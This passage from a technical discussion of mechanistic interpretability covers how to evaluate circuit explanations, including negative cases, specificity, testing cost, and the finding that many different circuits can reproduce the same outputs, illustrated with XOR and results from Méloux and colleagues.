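Some tasks have no natural negative cases. For example, every prompt for indirect object identification calls for a name. Researchers can still create negatives by writing similar sentences that call for another kind of word, or they can treat the model's errors as a separate group, as Zhang and colleagues did. Negatives are harder to find for a broad behaviour such as writing grammatical English, because it may be appropriate on every ordinary prompt. In that case, researchers can only report the one-sided score and say that specificity is unknown. Similarly,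 under *Criterion M4*, a study that hasn't measured a method's ability to detect circuits only partly meets the criterion.

A researcher may also claim to explain only why the model outputs "yes" on positive cases. This is a legitimate aim, but the toy model's constant bias would then count as an explanation. Even this limited claim therefore needs a contrast, such as the same picture with the object removed.

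A faithful circuit should reproduce the model's own false positives, so an evaluation should use the model's answers as the reference standard, and it should still include the negatives. In the invented example, the model mistakes 40 alligators for crocodiles. Suppose the circuit makes the same mistake on 36 of them. It then reproduces 90% of the model's yes answers on alligators but only 296 of its 460 no answers, or 64%. The other 164 of the circuit's 200 false positives are mistakes the model doesn't make.

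Two-sided tests take more computation. The example needs 6,500 pictures instead of 500. Testing one circuit for each of 1,000 classes would take 6.5 million runs, which is about five passes through ImageNet's 1.3 million training pictures, while training an image classifier usually takes dozens. The 100 random circuits would multiply the number of runs if every class needed its own set, but classes with circuits of the same size can share one.

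Concentrating tests on likely failures doesn't reliably reduce the number needed. Asiaee compared random sampling with an adaptive method that used past failures to choose the next test. To show that a poor reduced network was poor, the adaptive method needed a median of 118 tests and random sampling needed 88. To certify a borderline network, the adaptive method needed a median of 3,800 tests and random sampling needed 1,217.

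### Many circuits with the same answers

A circuit that gets every positive and negative case right may still not be the only possible explanation. For example, the logical function XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. More than one circuit may pass a test that covers all four input combinations.

| A | B | XOR | A or B | Not both | A but not B | B but not A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
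| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network could compute "A or B" and "not both A and B", then output 1 if both results are true. It could instead compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", then output 1 if either result is true. Both procedures have 100% sensitivity and specificity, but they use different intermediate steps.

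In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues looked for such alternatives in a network they had trained to compute XOR, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible circuit by itself and found 85 that computed the function perfectly. For each of these, they listed the logic-gate interpretations of its neurons that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

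Changing values inside the network didn't show which of the two procedures above it used either. Méloux and colleagues searched for neurons that could represent each procedure's intermediate steps. They found 159 ways to match a procedure to neurons so that swapping internal values always had the predicted effect, and these included matches for both procedures.

The 85 circuits may not be 85 different mechanisms, since some might differ only by a connection that doesn't affect the answer. The circuits also ran with the rest of the network removed, and a different kind of ablation might have ruled some of them out. Still, enlarging the hidden layers from two to five neurons each raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. In the last few layers of a larger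 network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits.

Language models can also have more than one route to the same answer. *Sparse Transformer* reports that 14 of 16 circuits with 20 neurons had a faithfulness of at least 0.95. But in five of the 16 cases, the right word kept more than a fifth of its original probability after the circuit was ablated, which indicates that other parts of the model also supported that word.

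*Explanation Multiplicity* found that different defensible analysis choices produced circuits that were functionally almost uncorrelated, so the circuits weren't simply one mechanism described in different ways. They were still more stable than random circuits of the same size.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Any circuit with low enough error rates on the pictures being searched can be used to find crocodiles, but explaining how the model recognises them requires more evidence. Choosing the smallest circuit isn't enough, because Méloux and colleagues found that selecting by size didn't leave a single explanation. They suggest requiring a causal reason for leaving out each component and testing an explanation against several criteria.
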